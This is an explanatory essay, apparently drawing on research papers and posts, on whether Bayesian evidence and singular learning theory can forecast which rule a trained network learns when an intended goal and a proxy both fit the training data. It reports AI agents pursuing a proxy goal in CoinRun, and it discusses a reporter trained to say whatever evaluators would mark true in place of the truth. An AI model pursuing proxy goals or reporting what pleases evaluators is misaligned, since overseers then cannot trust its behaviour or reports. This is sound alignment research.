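# Can Bayesian evidence predict whether a trained model learned the intended goal?

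## The intended rule, the proxy rule and what Bayesian evidence measures

A neural network learns from examples, and those examples usually fit more than one rule. Bayesian evidence is a statistical quantity for comparing explanations that all fit the same data, so it is a natural candidate for predicting which rule a network will learn. The best-known case of this ambiguity comes from CoinRun, a simple video game.

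*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test how well agents handle levels they have never seen. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right. Touching the coin earns the only reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on the game by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and training makes the ones that led to reward more likely. The coin was always at the right-hand end during training. When they later put it in random places, the agents still got past the obstacles competently but mostly ran past the coin to the end of the level.

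The reward was correct, but "get the coin" and "go right" called for the same moves on every training level. The *intended rule* is the input-output rule or objective that the developers wanted the model to learn, here getting the coin. A *proxy rule* is a different rule or objective that agrees with the intended one on all or nearly all of the training data, here going right. For agents, "intended goal" and "proxy goal" are often more natural terms. Training data are *ambiguous* when two or more rules fit them equally well. *Discriminating inputs* are inputs on which the intended rule and the proxy rule give different answers, such as a CoinRun level with the coin in the middle. The agents encountered no discriminating inputs until the test, which therefore involved a *distribution shift*, a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the model later meets.

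Langosco and colleagues call it *goal misgeneralization* when an agent keeps its skills outside the training distribution but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. An agent that got stuck at the first obstacle would also have failed, but in a different and usually less worrying way. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extended the definition beyond reinforcement learning and added the condition that the model must be capable of pursuing the intended goal in the new setting. One of its cases is the language model Gopher, prompted with ten example dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Every example had exactly two unknowns, so a question to the user always came before the answer. Given 6 + 2, Gopher responded "What's 6?"

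Inferring the learned rule from behaviour takes some care, even with inputs that distinguish the candidate rules. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment, their trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A policy of cycling randomly through rightward moves got it in 55.50%, so the agent's score is little evidence that it had partly learned to seek the coin. "Go right" is also only one candidate proxy. The coin had always sat beside a wall in training, so "go to the wall" fitted those levels just as well. Langosco and colleagues separated these two proxies by making the end wall permeable, and the agent carried on through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the critic, the part of the same system that estimates how much reward lies ahead, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so the system had learned two different proxies.

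A few training inputs that distinguish the intended rule from the proxy help a good deal, but they don't reliably prevent the model from learning the proxy. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure in CoinRun. In a maze game with a piece of cheese near the upper right corner, however, Langosco and colleagues found that agents kept using location as a proxy until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

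*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a level as non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal, and as distinguishing if some proxy-optimal policy falls short on the true goal by more than a chosen constant. The paper proves that if the share of distinguishing levels in training is no larger than the shortfall in reward that training tolerates, then some policy performs well enough to pass in training but still pursues the proxy after deployment. The theorem establishes that such a policy exists, but not how likely training is to produce it. That depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to favour some solutions over others that fit equally well. Shah and colleagues attribute the outcome to inductive bias plus chance, such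 as the random initial weights. Bayesian evidence is one way to quantify the bias.

### The marginal likelihood and the Occam factor

A Bayesian treatment of a network starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution over its weights before any data come in. Write w for the weights, D for the training data and M for the model, meaning the architecture together with the prior. The *likelihood* p(D | w, M) is the probability that the network with weights w gives to the training data (for labelled examples, to the labels given the inputs). Bayes' theorem combines prior and likelihood into the *posterior*, the distribution over weights once the data are in:

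p(w | D, M) = p(D | w, M) p(w | M) / p(D | M)

The denominator is the *marginal likelihood*, or Bayesian evidence. It is the average of the likelihood over the prior:

p(D | M) = ∫ p(D | w, M) p(w | M) dw

*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) describes Bayesian evidence as the probability that a model with weights drawn at random from the prior would generate the dataset.

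The University of Edinburgh course notes *Bayesian model choice* explain the intuition with a dice game. A computer picks at random between a ten-sided die and a million-sided one, rolls it and reports a 5. The ten-sided die produces a 5 with probability 1/10 and the million-sided die with probability 1/1,000,000, so the odds are 100,000 to 1 in favor of the ten-sided die, even though the computer was equally likely to pick either. Likewise, a model that can produce many datasets has to spread its probability thinly over them.

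Lotfi and colleagues illustrate this by comparing a straight line through the origin, f(x) = w₁x, with a polynomial of degree 100, f(x) = w₁x + w₂x² + … + w₁₀₀x¹⁰⁰. Every weight has an independent standard normal prior, and the data lie on a straight line. The polynomial can fit the data perfectly if w₂ to w₁₀₀ are all zero, so goodness of fit cannot distinguish the two models. But a random draw from the polynomial's prior almost never has all 99 of those weights close to zero, whereas a draw from the line's prior must only have about the right slope.

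The *Occam factor* measures that cost. It is the share of the prior that survives as posterior after the data come in, and when the posterior has a single peak the evidence is roughly

p(D | M) ≈ (likelihood at the best-fitting weights) × (posterior width / prior width)

where the second bracket is the Occam factor. Suppose, for the sake of a number, that the data pin each of the 99 extra weights down to a tenth of its prior range. Those weights alone then multiply the polynomial's evidence by 10⁻⁹⁹. MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, suggests picturing a model as a collection of mutually exclusive submodels, only one of which survives the data; the Occam factor is one divided by the number of submodels. A raw count of weights is therefore a poor guide. What matters is how finely the weights have to be tuned, and a huge network can have high evidence if a generous share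 of its prior fits the data.

MacKay's own worked example is closer to CoinRun, because it has two rules that fit the data exactly but disagree about what comes next. The data are the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. On one theory, each number is the previous one plus a fixed whole number, which gives "add 4" and predicts 15 and 19. On the other, each number is a cubic function of the previous one, x. The function −x³/11 + 9x²/11 + 23/11 also fits the sequence, but predicts −19.9 and 1043.8. MacKay lets the starting number and the added number range from −50 to 50, and makes the cubic's coefficients fractions with numerators from −50 to 50 and denominators from 1 to 50. The probability of the data is about 1 in 10,000 under the arithmetic theory (101 possible starts times 101 possible steps) and about 2.5 × 10⁻¹² under the cubic theory, so the odds are forty million to one for "add 4".

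That figure depends on priors that MacKay chose by hand. MacKay acknowledges this and argues that the details do not change the direction of the effect, which is reasonable when the example has only four numbers and two written-out theories. A neural network's prior is a distribution over millions of weights, and it is much harder to say which rules it favours.

### The chain rule and code length

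The chain rule of probability gives the evidence a second form:

log p(D | M) = Σᵢ log p(Dᵢ | D₁, …, Dᵢ₋₁, M)

Each term is the log probability the model gives the next example after updating on all the earlier ones. In MacKay's sequence, the arithmetic theory gives probability 1/101 to each of the first two numbers and 1 to each of the others, since two numbers determine the step. The cubic theory has three coefficients to determine, so the probability it gives the sequence keeps falling through the fourth number.

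Lotfi and colleagues object to the full sum as a guide to performance on new data, because the early terms weigh as much as the late ones. A model with a vague prior predicts its first few examples badly, and those bad predictions stay in the total even if the model learns fast and predicts well from then on. Their alternative, the *conditional marginal likelihood*, drops the first m − 1 terms:

log p(Dₘ, …, Dₙ | D₁, …, Dₘ₋₁, M) = Σᵢ₌ₘⁿ log p(Dᵢ | D₁, …, Dᵢ₋₁, M)

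The conditional marginal likelihood is the probability of the later part of the training data given the earlier part, averaged over the posterior from the earlier part. Given the first two numbers of the sequence, the remaining numbers have probability 1 under the arithmetic theory.

The late terms resemble a test on fresh data, but the data are of the same kind as before, which is a serious limit when the training data are ambiguous. An agent that goes right and an agent that goes for the coin do equally well on the later training levels, and neither sum contains a term for an input that would distinguish them. If the evidence favours one of two rules that fit the training data equally well, the preference has to come from the prior.

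The evidence also determines a message length in bits. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) describes Alice, who has a list of inputs and their labels, and Bob, who has only the inputs. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probability model, and it gives the labels probability p, Alice needs −log₂ p bits (plus at most one more for the whole list), so more probable labels take fewer bits. When p is the marginal likelihood, the message takes −log₂ p(D | M) bits, so the model with the highest evidence gives the shortest message. MacKay's four numbers take about 13 bits under the arithmetic theory and about 39 under the cubic one.

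The *description length* of the labels is the number of bits it takes to transmit them given the inputs, including the bits needed to account for the model. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains that there is more than one way to account for the model, because a family of possible networks does not determine a code until someone chooses how to combine them. In a two-part code, Alice sends the weights first and then the labels, encoded using the network's predictions. In a prequential code, Alice sends no weights. She and Bob agree on a training procedure beforehand. Alice sends a first batch of labels, both of them train on it, and she encodes the next batch using the network they now share. They repeat this until all the labels are sent. This protocol follows the chain rule, but uses a single trained network at each step instead of the Bayesian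 average.

A network's description length depends so heavily on the coding scheme that the figure means little unless the scheme is specified. For MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, Blier and Ollivier report that sending the labels without any model takes 199 kilobits. A two-part code with 32 bits per weight takes more than 8.6 megabits, which makes the network look far too complex for the task. The prequential code takes 4.1 kilobits.

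In a two-part code, two rules that fit the labels equally well differ only in the length of the rule's description. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) weigh that length against the length of the encoded labels to forecast when a network will rely on a simple but unreliable feature. A related result in learning theory, the *PAC-Bayes bound*, guarantees that, with high probability, a randomized predictor's expected error on new data from the training distribution exceeds its training error by at most a margin that grows with the predictor's divergence from a prior.

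### Three separate questions

Discussions of goal misgeneralization easily run together three questions:

1. Which rule will training tend to find? This concerns an architecture, a dataset and a training procedure, and the answer is a probability, since different random starts can end in different places.
2. Which rule has this particular network found? This concerns one set of weights after training.
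3. Which rule did the developers intend? This concerns people.

Bayesian evidence is a natural tool for forecasting which rule training will produce, but a forecast does not settle which rule a particular network learned. If nine training runs in ten end in the proxy rule, a developer with one finished network still wants to know whether that network learned it. When inputs that distinguish the two rules are available, the obvious test is to run the network on them, as Langosco and colleagues did with the permeable wall. A Bayesian measure is mostly of interest when nobody can build such inputs or nobody has thought of them.

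Neither the weights nor ambiguous training data can show what the developers intended. In another of the maze experiments, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time. This clearly shows what the agent learned, but whether choosing the gem counts as a failure depends on whether the developers cared about shape or colour, and every training maze fits both. Similarly, whoever set MacKay's sequence puzzle may have intended the cubic, even with odds of forty million to one against it.

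Armstrong and colleagues show how the missing information can come from outside the training data. Their system looked at unlabelled images from the new CoinRun levels and produced two candidate reward functions, one matching "get the coin" and the other "go right". A human overseer then chose between them, which provided one bit of information. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

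In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider how to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers cannot observe. Their example is a weather reporter that must say whether the sun was shining when nobody has measured sunshine. The intended rule is to answer honestly, and the proxy rule is to give whatever answer the evaluators would mark as true. They prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback in training is correct. Training could still be likely to produce one, so a measure that could estimate the odds before deployment would be useful.

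### Comparing models and comparing regions of one model

People mostly use Bayesian evidence to compare whole models, such as two architectures. CoinRun-playing networks of different sizes can each represent both "go right" and "get the coin", with different weights for each rule. If one architecture has higher evidence, its prior as a whole assigns more probability to the training data, but this doesn't show which rule contributes most of that probability.

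The comparison that does bear on proxy and intended rules takes place inside a single model. Let U be the region of weight space where networks follow the proxy rule, and V the region where they follow the intended rule. Each region has its own evidence:

Z(U) = ∫ p(D | w, M) p(w | M) dw, with w running over U only

This is the same integral as before, taken over fewer weights. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare a simple solution that doesn't do what the developers want with a complex one that does. The posterior probability of U is Z(U)/Z(W), where W is the whole weight space, and the odds of the proxy against the intended rule are Z(U)/Z(V).

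If a set of regions covers the whole space without overlap, their evidences add up to the evidence of the model. It is almost impossible to tell from this total how the evidence is divided among the regions. In the terms of *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), the region with the lowest free energy (the negative logarithm of its evidence) determines the total nearly by itself. If the proxy region has evidence 10⁻⁴⁰ and the intended region 10⁻⁴³, the total is 10⁻⁴⁰ to within about a tenth of a percent. Swapping the two values leaves the total unchanged but changes the odds from a thousand to one for the proxy to a thousand to one against it.

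The distinction between comparing two models and comparing two regions of one model depends partly on how the models are defined. MacKay's arithmetic and cubic theories are separate models, but adding a switch that selects either with equal probability makes them two regions of one model, with the same odds of forty million to one. In practice, the difference is that MacKay specified both theories in advance, whereas nobody specifies the region of weight space where a network goes for the coin. To tell whether a given set of weights belongs to U or to V, someone has to run the network on inputs where the two rules lead to different behavior, or understand its workings well enough to predict what it would do on them. Either method requires having already thought of both rules. A CoinRun researcher who had listed only "get the coin" and "go to the wall" would have missed the rule the agent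 followed.

Z(U)/Z(W) is the probability that a random draw from the posterior lands in U, but ordinary training does not draw from the posterior. It uses stochastic gradient descent, which starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the error on one batch of examples after another. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that the weights it finds are not necessarily the ones with the highest posterior probability. Reinforcement learning is even further from the textbook setting, because the agent's actions affect which data it sees, so there is no fixed D to put into the formula.

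## What theory says when two rules fit the training data equally well

If training drew a network's weights at random from the posterior, the odds of getting the proxy rule rather than the intended one would be Z(U)/Z(V). That ratio can be very far from 1 even when the two rules fit the training data equally well. Whether gradient descent comes close to sampling from the posterior is an empirical question.

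### Posterior odds and prior volume

In the simplest case, every network in U and in V gives the training data the same likelihood, ℓ. It comes outside both integrals and cancels:

Z(U) / Z(V) = ℓ P(U) / ℓ P(V) = P(U) / P(V)

Here P(U) is the share of the prior that lies in U, or U's *prior volume*. The odds after training equal the odds before it. Suppose a network has 20 switches instead of weights, each equally likely to be on or off. If "go right" needs five switches in particular positions and "get the coin" needs eight, their prior volumes are 1/32 and 1/256. The odds are then eight to one in favor of "go right", however many ambiguous levels the agent trains on.

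Real weights are continuous, and a network that almost follows a rule usually fits slightly worse than one that follows it exactly. With ten examples the difference hardly matters, but with a million it adds up. Let L(w) be the *loss*, the average negative log-probability that the network with weights w gives to a training example, so that the likelihood of n examples is e^(−nL(w)). If a network's loss is higher than the best in its region by ε, its likelihood is lower by a factor of e^(nε). That factor is close to 1 when ε is far below 1/n and enormous when ε is far above it. So only the networks within about 1/n of the best loss contribute much:

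Z(U) ≈ e^(−nL(u)) × vol(1/n)

where u is the best-fitting network in U, and vol(ε) is the prior volume of the networks in U whose loss is within ε of L(u). As n grows, the tolerance tightens and the volume shrinks. If it shrinks faster around one rule than around the other, the odds keep moving, even though the rules themselves fit every example equally well.

### Singular models and the local learning coefficient

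How fast the volume shrinks depends on the shape of the loss around the solution. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, call a statistical model *regular* if no two settings of the weights give the same predictions and every small change in the weights alters the predictions to first order. Near its best weights, the loss of a regular model with d weights is bowl-shaped, like a sum of d squares. The networks whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill an ellipsoid whose width is proportional to √ε, so their volume is proportional to ε^(d/2). The exponent is d/2 at every such minimum, so if neural networks were regular, the exponent could not distinguish a proxy rule from an intended one.

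Neural networks are *singular*, meaning that they break these conditions. Many networks use neurons that pass positive inputs on unchanged and output zero otherwise. Doubling the weights going into such a neuron and halving the weights coming out doesn't change the function the network computes. In the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a mathematician who works on singular models, calls such symmetries boring because they exist for any weights. The interesting freedom to change weights without changing the function varies from one solution to another. For example, if a solution sets all of a neuron's outgoing weights to zero, the incoming weights can take any values, which isn't true of a solution that relies on that neuron.

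Murfet gives the example of a model with ten weights. Near one solution the loss looks like a sum of ten squares, and near another it looks like a sum of eight, with the other two weights free to vary without changing the loss. The volume exponent is 5 for the first solution and 4 for the second.

The *local learning coefficient* (LLC) is this exponent in general. For weights w* at a local minimum of the loss, take the volume of the nearby weights whose loss is within ε of L(w*). As ε approaches zero,

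vol(ε) ∝ ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

where λ is the LLC and m, the multiplicity, is a secondary correction. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) introduced it as a local version of a coefficient that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe had defined for whole models. As *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) points out, the exponent also gives the amount of extra information needed to halve an already small error. With an LLC of 4, halving the tolerated error cuts the volume by a factor of 16, so it takes four more bits to specify weights that are good enough. With an LLC of 5 it takes five bits.

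Watanabe's singular learning theory treats solutions with a lower local learning coefficient (LLC) as simpler. A single weight w has an LLC of 1/2 if the loss is w², but 1/4 if the loss is w⁴, which is flatter around its minimum. The LLC is therefore not always half of a whole number of weights. Researchers can estimate the LLC of a trained network by sampling weights near the trained ones.

### The free energy formula

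Setting the tolerance to 1/n turns the volume into roughly n^(−λ), which is the region's Occam factor. Taking the negative logarithm of the evidence then gives Watanabe's formula for the free energy of a region:

F(U) = nL(u) + λ(u) log n − (m(u) − 1) log log n + terms that stay bounded as n grows

Here L(u) is the loss on the actual training data. The formula is asymptotic, so it becomes accurate as n goes to infinity, and it holds under certain technical conditions. For two regions, each around its own local minimum, the log-odds of U against V are

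log [Z(U)/Z(V)] ≈ n [L(v) − L(u)] + [λ(v) − λ(u)] log n

The first term measures how much better u fits, and the second how much simpler it is. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*, and each nat multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72.

Suppose the proxy and the intended rule have exactly equal loss, and the proxy's LLC is lower by 2. In the sum-of-squares picture, the intended rule then constrains four more directions in weight space, a tiny difference for a network with millions of weights. With n = 1,000,000 training examples, the log-odds in favour of the proxy are 2 × ln(1,000,000) ≈ 27.6 nats, or about a trillion to one. With 1,000 examples, the odds would be about a million to one. Adding ambiguous data therefore always shifts the odds further towards the simpler rule. On this calculation, a developer who responds to goal misgeneralization by collecting more data of the same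 kind would make the problem worse.

Now suppose the intended rule's LLC is still higher by 2, but its loss is lower by 0.0001 nats per example. This would happen if one training example in 50,000 distinguished the rules and the proxy's loss was 5 nats higher on each of those examples. The log-odds for the proxy are then 2 ln n − 0.0001n.

| Training examples | Simplicity term, for the proxy (nats) | Fit term, for the intended rule (nats) | Approximate odds |
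|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 18.4 | 1 | 37 million to 1 for the proxy |
| 100,000 | 23.0 | 10 | 450,000 to 1 for the proxy |
| 200,000 | 24.4 | 20 | 82 to 1 for the proxy |
| 250,000 | 24.9 | 25 | roughly even |
| 300,000 | 25.2 | 30 | 119 to 1 for the intended rule |
| 1,000,000 | 27.6 | 100 | 10³¹ to 1 for the intended rule |

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues state that the posterior favours the simpler but less accurate solution as long as n/log n, where n is the number of training examples, is below the gap in local learning coefficient (LLC) divided by the gap in loss. Here that ratio is 2/0.0001 = 20,000, so the posterior switches to the more accurate solution at about 250,000 examples, of which only about five distinguish the two rules.

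The flip is also abrupt. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* explains that a regular model's posterior narrows smoothly around a single solution as data accumulate. A singular model's posterior can instead jump from one region to another, as it does in the table between 200,000 and 300,000 examples.

### What the omitted terms could change

Both calculations leave out the multiplicity and the bounded terms. The multiplicity usually matters less. If the intended rule's multiplicity is higher by one, the log-odds shift towards it by log log n. At a million examples, that shift is 2.6 nats, which divides the trillion-to-one odds by about 14.

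The bounded terms are more troublesome. They include the curvature of the loss around each solution and the density of the prior there. Suppose the prior on each weight is a standard normal and the squared weights of the proxy solution add up to 60 more than those of the intended one. The prior density at the proxy is then lower by a factor of e³⁰, and this 30-nat penalty outweighs the 27.6 nats in the proxy's favour. In a network with a million weights, the squares of a random draw from the prior add up to about a million, so a difference of 60 would be unremarkable. The log n term eventually outweighs the bounded terms because it keeps growing, but with an LLC gap of 2, it takes more than three million examples to overcome 30 nats and about 5 × 10²¹ to overcome 100.

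A constant also moves the flip in the second calculation. Ten nats in favour of the intended rule would make it happen earlier, at about 137,000 examples, and ten nats against the intended rule would delay it to about 356,000.

Murfet acknowledges in the AXRP interview that theorists don't know the lower-order terms, which could prevent the predicted jumps from happening even in toy systems. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* adds that Watanabe's limit keeps the number of weights fixed while the number of examples goes to infinity, whereas real networks have a huge number of weights. In the worst case, the number of examples needed before the formula is reliable grows exponentially with some power of the number of weights.

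That essay also points out that exact singularities are fragile. For a single weight with loss w⁴ + 0.000001w², the first term dominates at tolerances above about 10⁻¹², and the volume shrinks as if the LLC were 1/4. As the tolerance goes to zero, the second term dominates and the LLC is 1/2, but this matters only with more than about a trillion examples. The LLC in a theorem can therefore differ from the value that is useful at a realistic n.

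One of the essay's examples is a network that learns to add numbers modulo a fixed number. In a calculation that experiments confirmed, each neuron's weights behave like random draws from a common distribution, and the leading part of the free energy does not come from a basin around any singularity. The essay grants that worst cases may not be typical, and it mainly objects to treating successful measurements as confirmation of the asymptotic theory. That objection seems fair. The direction of an LLC gap may well be informative, but no one should rely on "a trillion to one" as a forecast. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) avoids part of this difficulty by directly estimating the volume around a network, which includes the constant, instead of the rate at which that volume shrinks.

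### Simple for a particular network

Even with the constants under control, "simpler" here means only having a lower LLC, and *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* argues that a function with a low LLC need not be simple. Which functions a Bayesian learner favours depends on its prior and on which function each setting of its weights produces. According to the post, singular learning theory abstracts away from both. The post's example is a polynomial model with 15 weights. Murfet replied that he was not sure the example works, but agreed that someone could construct one that does.

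Of two functions, the one most people would call more complicated can have the lower LLC. For example, a model with a single weight w and output (2w − w²)x² outputs zero for every x at w = 0, and x² at w = 1. Shifting the weight by a small amount δ changes the coefficient of x² by about 2δ near w = 0, but by only δ² near w = 1. With squared error, the LLC is therefore 1/2 when zero is the function to be learned and 1/4 when it is x².

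Murfet answers that the LLC is meant to measure how finely a particular model has to tune its weights to represent a function, not how complex the function itself is. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, measures the latter. *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* also objects that the coefficient does depend on the prior, the data distribution and the map from weights to predictions. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because the critical post also says that in real neural networks, regions with a low LLC probably do correspond to simple functions.

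We can't infer a rule's LLC from its description in words. "Go right" is shorter than "get the coin", but a network that receives the coin's coordinates as an input might need less tuning to chase the coin than one that has to find it among pixels. Any comparison of the two rules therefore has to account for the architecture and prior.

The volume around a solution also depends on the training distribution. Ambiguous training data contains no inputs where the two rules disagree, so weights that affect the output only on those inputs have no effect on the training loss. These weights can vary freely, which adds to the volume. Some of the networks in that volume may follow neither rule once the coin moves. The formula for the odds assumes two separate minima, but a continuous valley of equally good weights may connect the proxy to the intended rule. Foré mentions another result of Watanabe's,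 that a Bayesian learner's expected error on new data is about λ/n. This result assumes that the new data comes from the training distribution, so it does not cover levels with the coin elsewhere.

U and V are only labels in the formula, so a correct theory will predict the proxy if the proxy is the simpler rule. Sometimes simplicity favors the intended rule instead. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained on linear regression problems, where the solution that generalized to new problems had a lower estimated LLC than the one that memorized the training problems.

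The formula also compares only the solutions it is given. In the earlier case of equal loss and a million examples, an unlisted third rule could have an LLC lower than the proxy's by 1. The odds of a trillion to one between the two listed rules would still be right, but the third rule would be a million times more probable than the proxy, so nearly all the posterior would lie in a region that the comparison left out.

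### Separating goals from planning errors

Inputs on which two rules disagree show which rule a network follows. But some explanations of behaviour agree on every possible input, so no input can distinguish them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines this problem for an AI system that tries to infer what a human wants by observing them.

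Armstrong and Mindermann model a human as a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the human's biases and mistakes, and the resulting behaviour, or policy, is π = p(R). They assume the observer knows π perfectly in every situation, so further tests of behaviour can't help. Any reward function is still possible, because the planner could be one that outputs π whatever the reward.

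The usual remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity and show that degenerate explanations do very well on it. One pairs a planner that always outputs the policy π with a reward of zero for everything. Another pairs a planner that chooses the action with the largest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for doing whatever π does. Any correct pair can be used to generate π by running its planner on its reward. Given π, each degenerate pair takes only a few more lines of code. So no correct pair can be much simpler than the degenerate ones, at least in a programming language where these operations are short to write.

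A more troubling result is that every pair (p, R) has a counterpart (−p, −R), in which the reward is negated and the planner acts as if its reward had the opposite sign. For example, the first pair might describe someone who likes chocolate and so buys it, and the second someone who hates chocolate but buys it because they reliably act against their own preferences. Both pairs predict the same behaviour and have nearly the same complexity, but a system designed to satisfy the second person's preferences would take the chocolate away.

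The paper also argues that the pair people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the simplest ones, but labels this a conjecture. Human biases are intricate. For example, anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences what people will pay, seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgments of what is rational differ between cultures, and even within one person over time. Nobody has found a simple procedure for deriving preferences from behaviour.

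This part of the argument is the weakest, because the reasonable pair could be complicated without being more complicated than its rivals, which have to generate the same behaviour. If the shortest program for a person's behaviour happened to use something like their real preferences and biases, the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer. The result about reversal still holds despite this objection. A few bits for the extra minus signs might favour one pair over the other, but only by a small fixed factor, and which pair they favour depends on the choice of programming language.

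Another objection is that the argument would prove too much, because it would also apply to physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe by laws and initial conditions, but one could put the whole history into the initial conditions and have laws that do nothing. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* responds with the example of a theory that makes the same predictions as general relativity. No data could distinguish the two, but it makes no practical difference which one a physicist uses. The choice between preferences does matter, because people usually infer preferences in order to act on them.

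Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions* that observation alone can't supply, namely beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational. They don't regard the problem as hopeless. People judge one another's preferences and often agree, so they must already share such assumptions.

The CoinRun agent could be described as wanting to go right, or as wanting the coin and being bad at getting it when it has been moved. Both descriptions fit everything the agent does, in training and in the test. Bayesian evidence over weights can't distinguish them, because they describe the same function and therefore the same region of weight space. A developer can predict the agent's behaviour without settling the question, but attributing a goal to the agent requires an assumption about competence. Langosco and colleagues made one when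 they treated the agent's skill at passing obstacles as evidence that it was pursuing something other than the coin. All of this assumes that behaviour is the only evidence available. Evidence from inside the network, such as whether it represents the coin's position at all, could make one description much more natural than the other.

### The case for a theory of how data select structure

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the free energy formula in a broader argument about AI alignment, which they define as ensuring that a system is trying to do what a human wants it to do. Most current methods, such as fine-tuning on selected examples or training on people's preferences between outputs, work by changing the training data. The data shape the network's internal structure, which determines how the network behaves in new situations. Developers control the data but understand little about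 either of these steps. The researchers conclude that aligning systems this way requires a scientific theory of how data shape structure.

The calculation in which the posterior switches to the intended rule at 250,000 examples shows why the authors think good data are not enough. The intended rule fits the data better than any other, so in one sense the developers specified it correctly, but with fewer examples the posterior still favours the proxy. The authors expect real cases to be similar, because human values involve many contingent rules, edge cases and fine distinctions, and a heuristic that complies on most training inputs could use fewer effective parameters. They add that compressing a finished model to run on a phone may make the problem worse, because compression trades some accuracy for lower complexity.

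This is plausible, but the formula shows only that a simpler, misaligned solution can win, given the right gaps in LLC and loss. The size and sign of those gaps are open questions for anything as complicated as human values. A network that has already learned much about people might need little extra tuning to represent what they want.

The authors answer two opposing views. One is that trial and error is enough, since machine learning got this far with hardly any theory. They reply with the example of the steam engine, which tinkerers developed without thermodynamics until engines ran at pressures and temperatures where accidents killed people. The analogy also supports trial and error, because useful engines came long before the theory. As an argument for theory, it is most persuasive where testing in advance is impossible.

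*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* agrees that understanding inductive bias would be valuable for alignment, but recommends a different theory, which directly studies how many settings of the weights produce each function. The post claims that this number falls exponentially with the function's complexity, and that training is roughly like sampling at random from the weights that fit the data. If so, the ratio of prior volumes would mostly determine which function training finds, and the calculation would not need a limit of infinite data. When two rules fit equally well, this theory also predicts that the network will learn the one that is simpler for it, so the two theories differ more in how they calculate the forecast than in which rule they favor.

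The other opposing view is that nobody will ever understand networks well enough, and that effort should go into policy and safeguards around deployed systems. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply that fairly simple techniques have already found interpretable structure inside large language models, but they concede that the degree of understanding needed for safety may be out of reach.

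## Whether gradient training selects solutions as a Bayesian posterior would

Any forecast from Bayesian evidence assumes that training ends in each region of weight space about as often as random draws from the posterior would land there. Gradient descent is a different process from drawing at random from the posterior, so this need not be true.

The posterior probability of a region could differ from the chance that training ends there. If regions are like lakes, the posterior probability is like a lake's surface area, and the chance that training ends there is like the lake's share of the rain, which depends on its catchment, the land that drains into it. Large lakes may usually have large catchments, but a small lake at the foot of a long valley can collect more water than a large one on a plateau.

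In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose split the odds after training into two parts. For two regions U and V that both fit the training data well,

log-odds of U against V = log (volume ratio) + log (density ratio)

The volume ratio compares how much of the initialization distribution lies in each region. The density ratio compares how strongly training concentrates networks in each region, relative to that starting volume. Suppose the proxy has 1,000 times the volume of the intended rule, but training concentrates networks 20 times as strongly around the intended rule. The odds are then 50 to 1 in favor of the proxy. If that factor were 5,000, the odds would be 5 to 1 in favor of the intended rule. When both rules fit the data equally well, Bayesian evidence measures only the volume ratio.

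The density ratio drops out for *Langevin dynamics*, a kind of gradient descent in which every step adds random noise that is equally strong in all directions. After long enough, the weights are samples from the posterior. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), the probability that such a sample comes from a particular minimum is proportional to the evidence for that minimum. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is also noisy, because each step uses only a small batch of examples, but its noise would have to be the same everywhere and in every direction for this result to apply. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) makes the narrower claim that SGD with a constant learning rate moves toward an optimum and then bounces around it, and that with the right settings this bouncing approximates a posterior.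 This describes only the area around one optimum, but a developer worried about a proxy wants to know which optimum training will reach.

### Counting the functions that training finds

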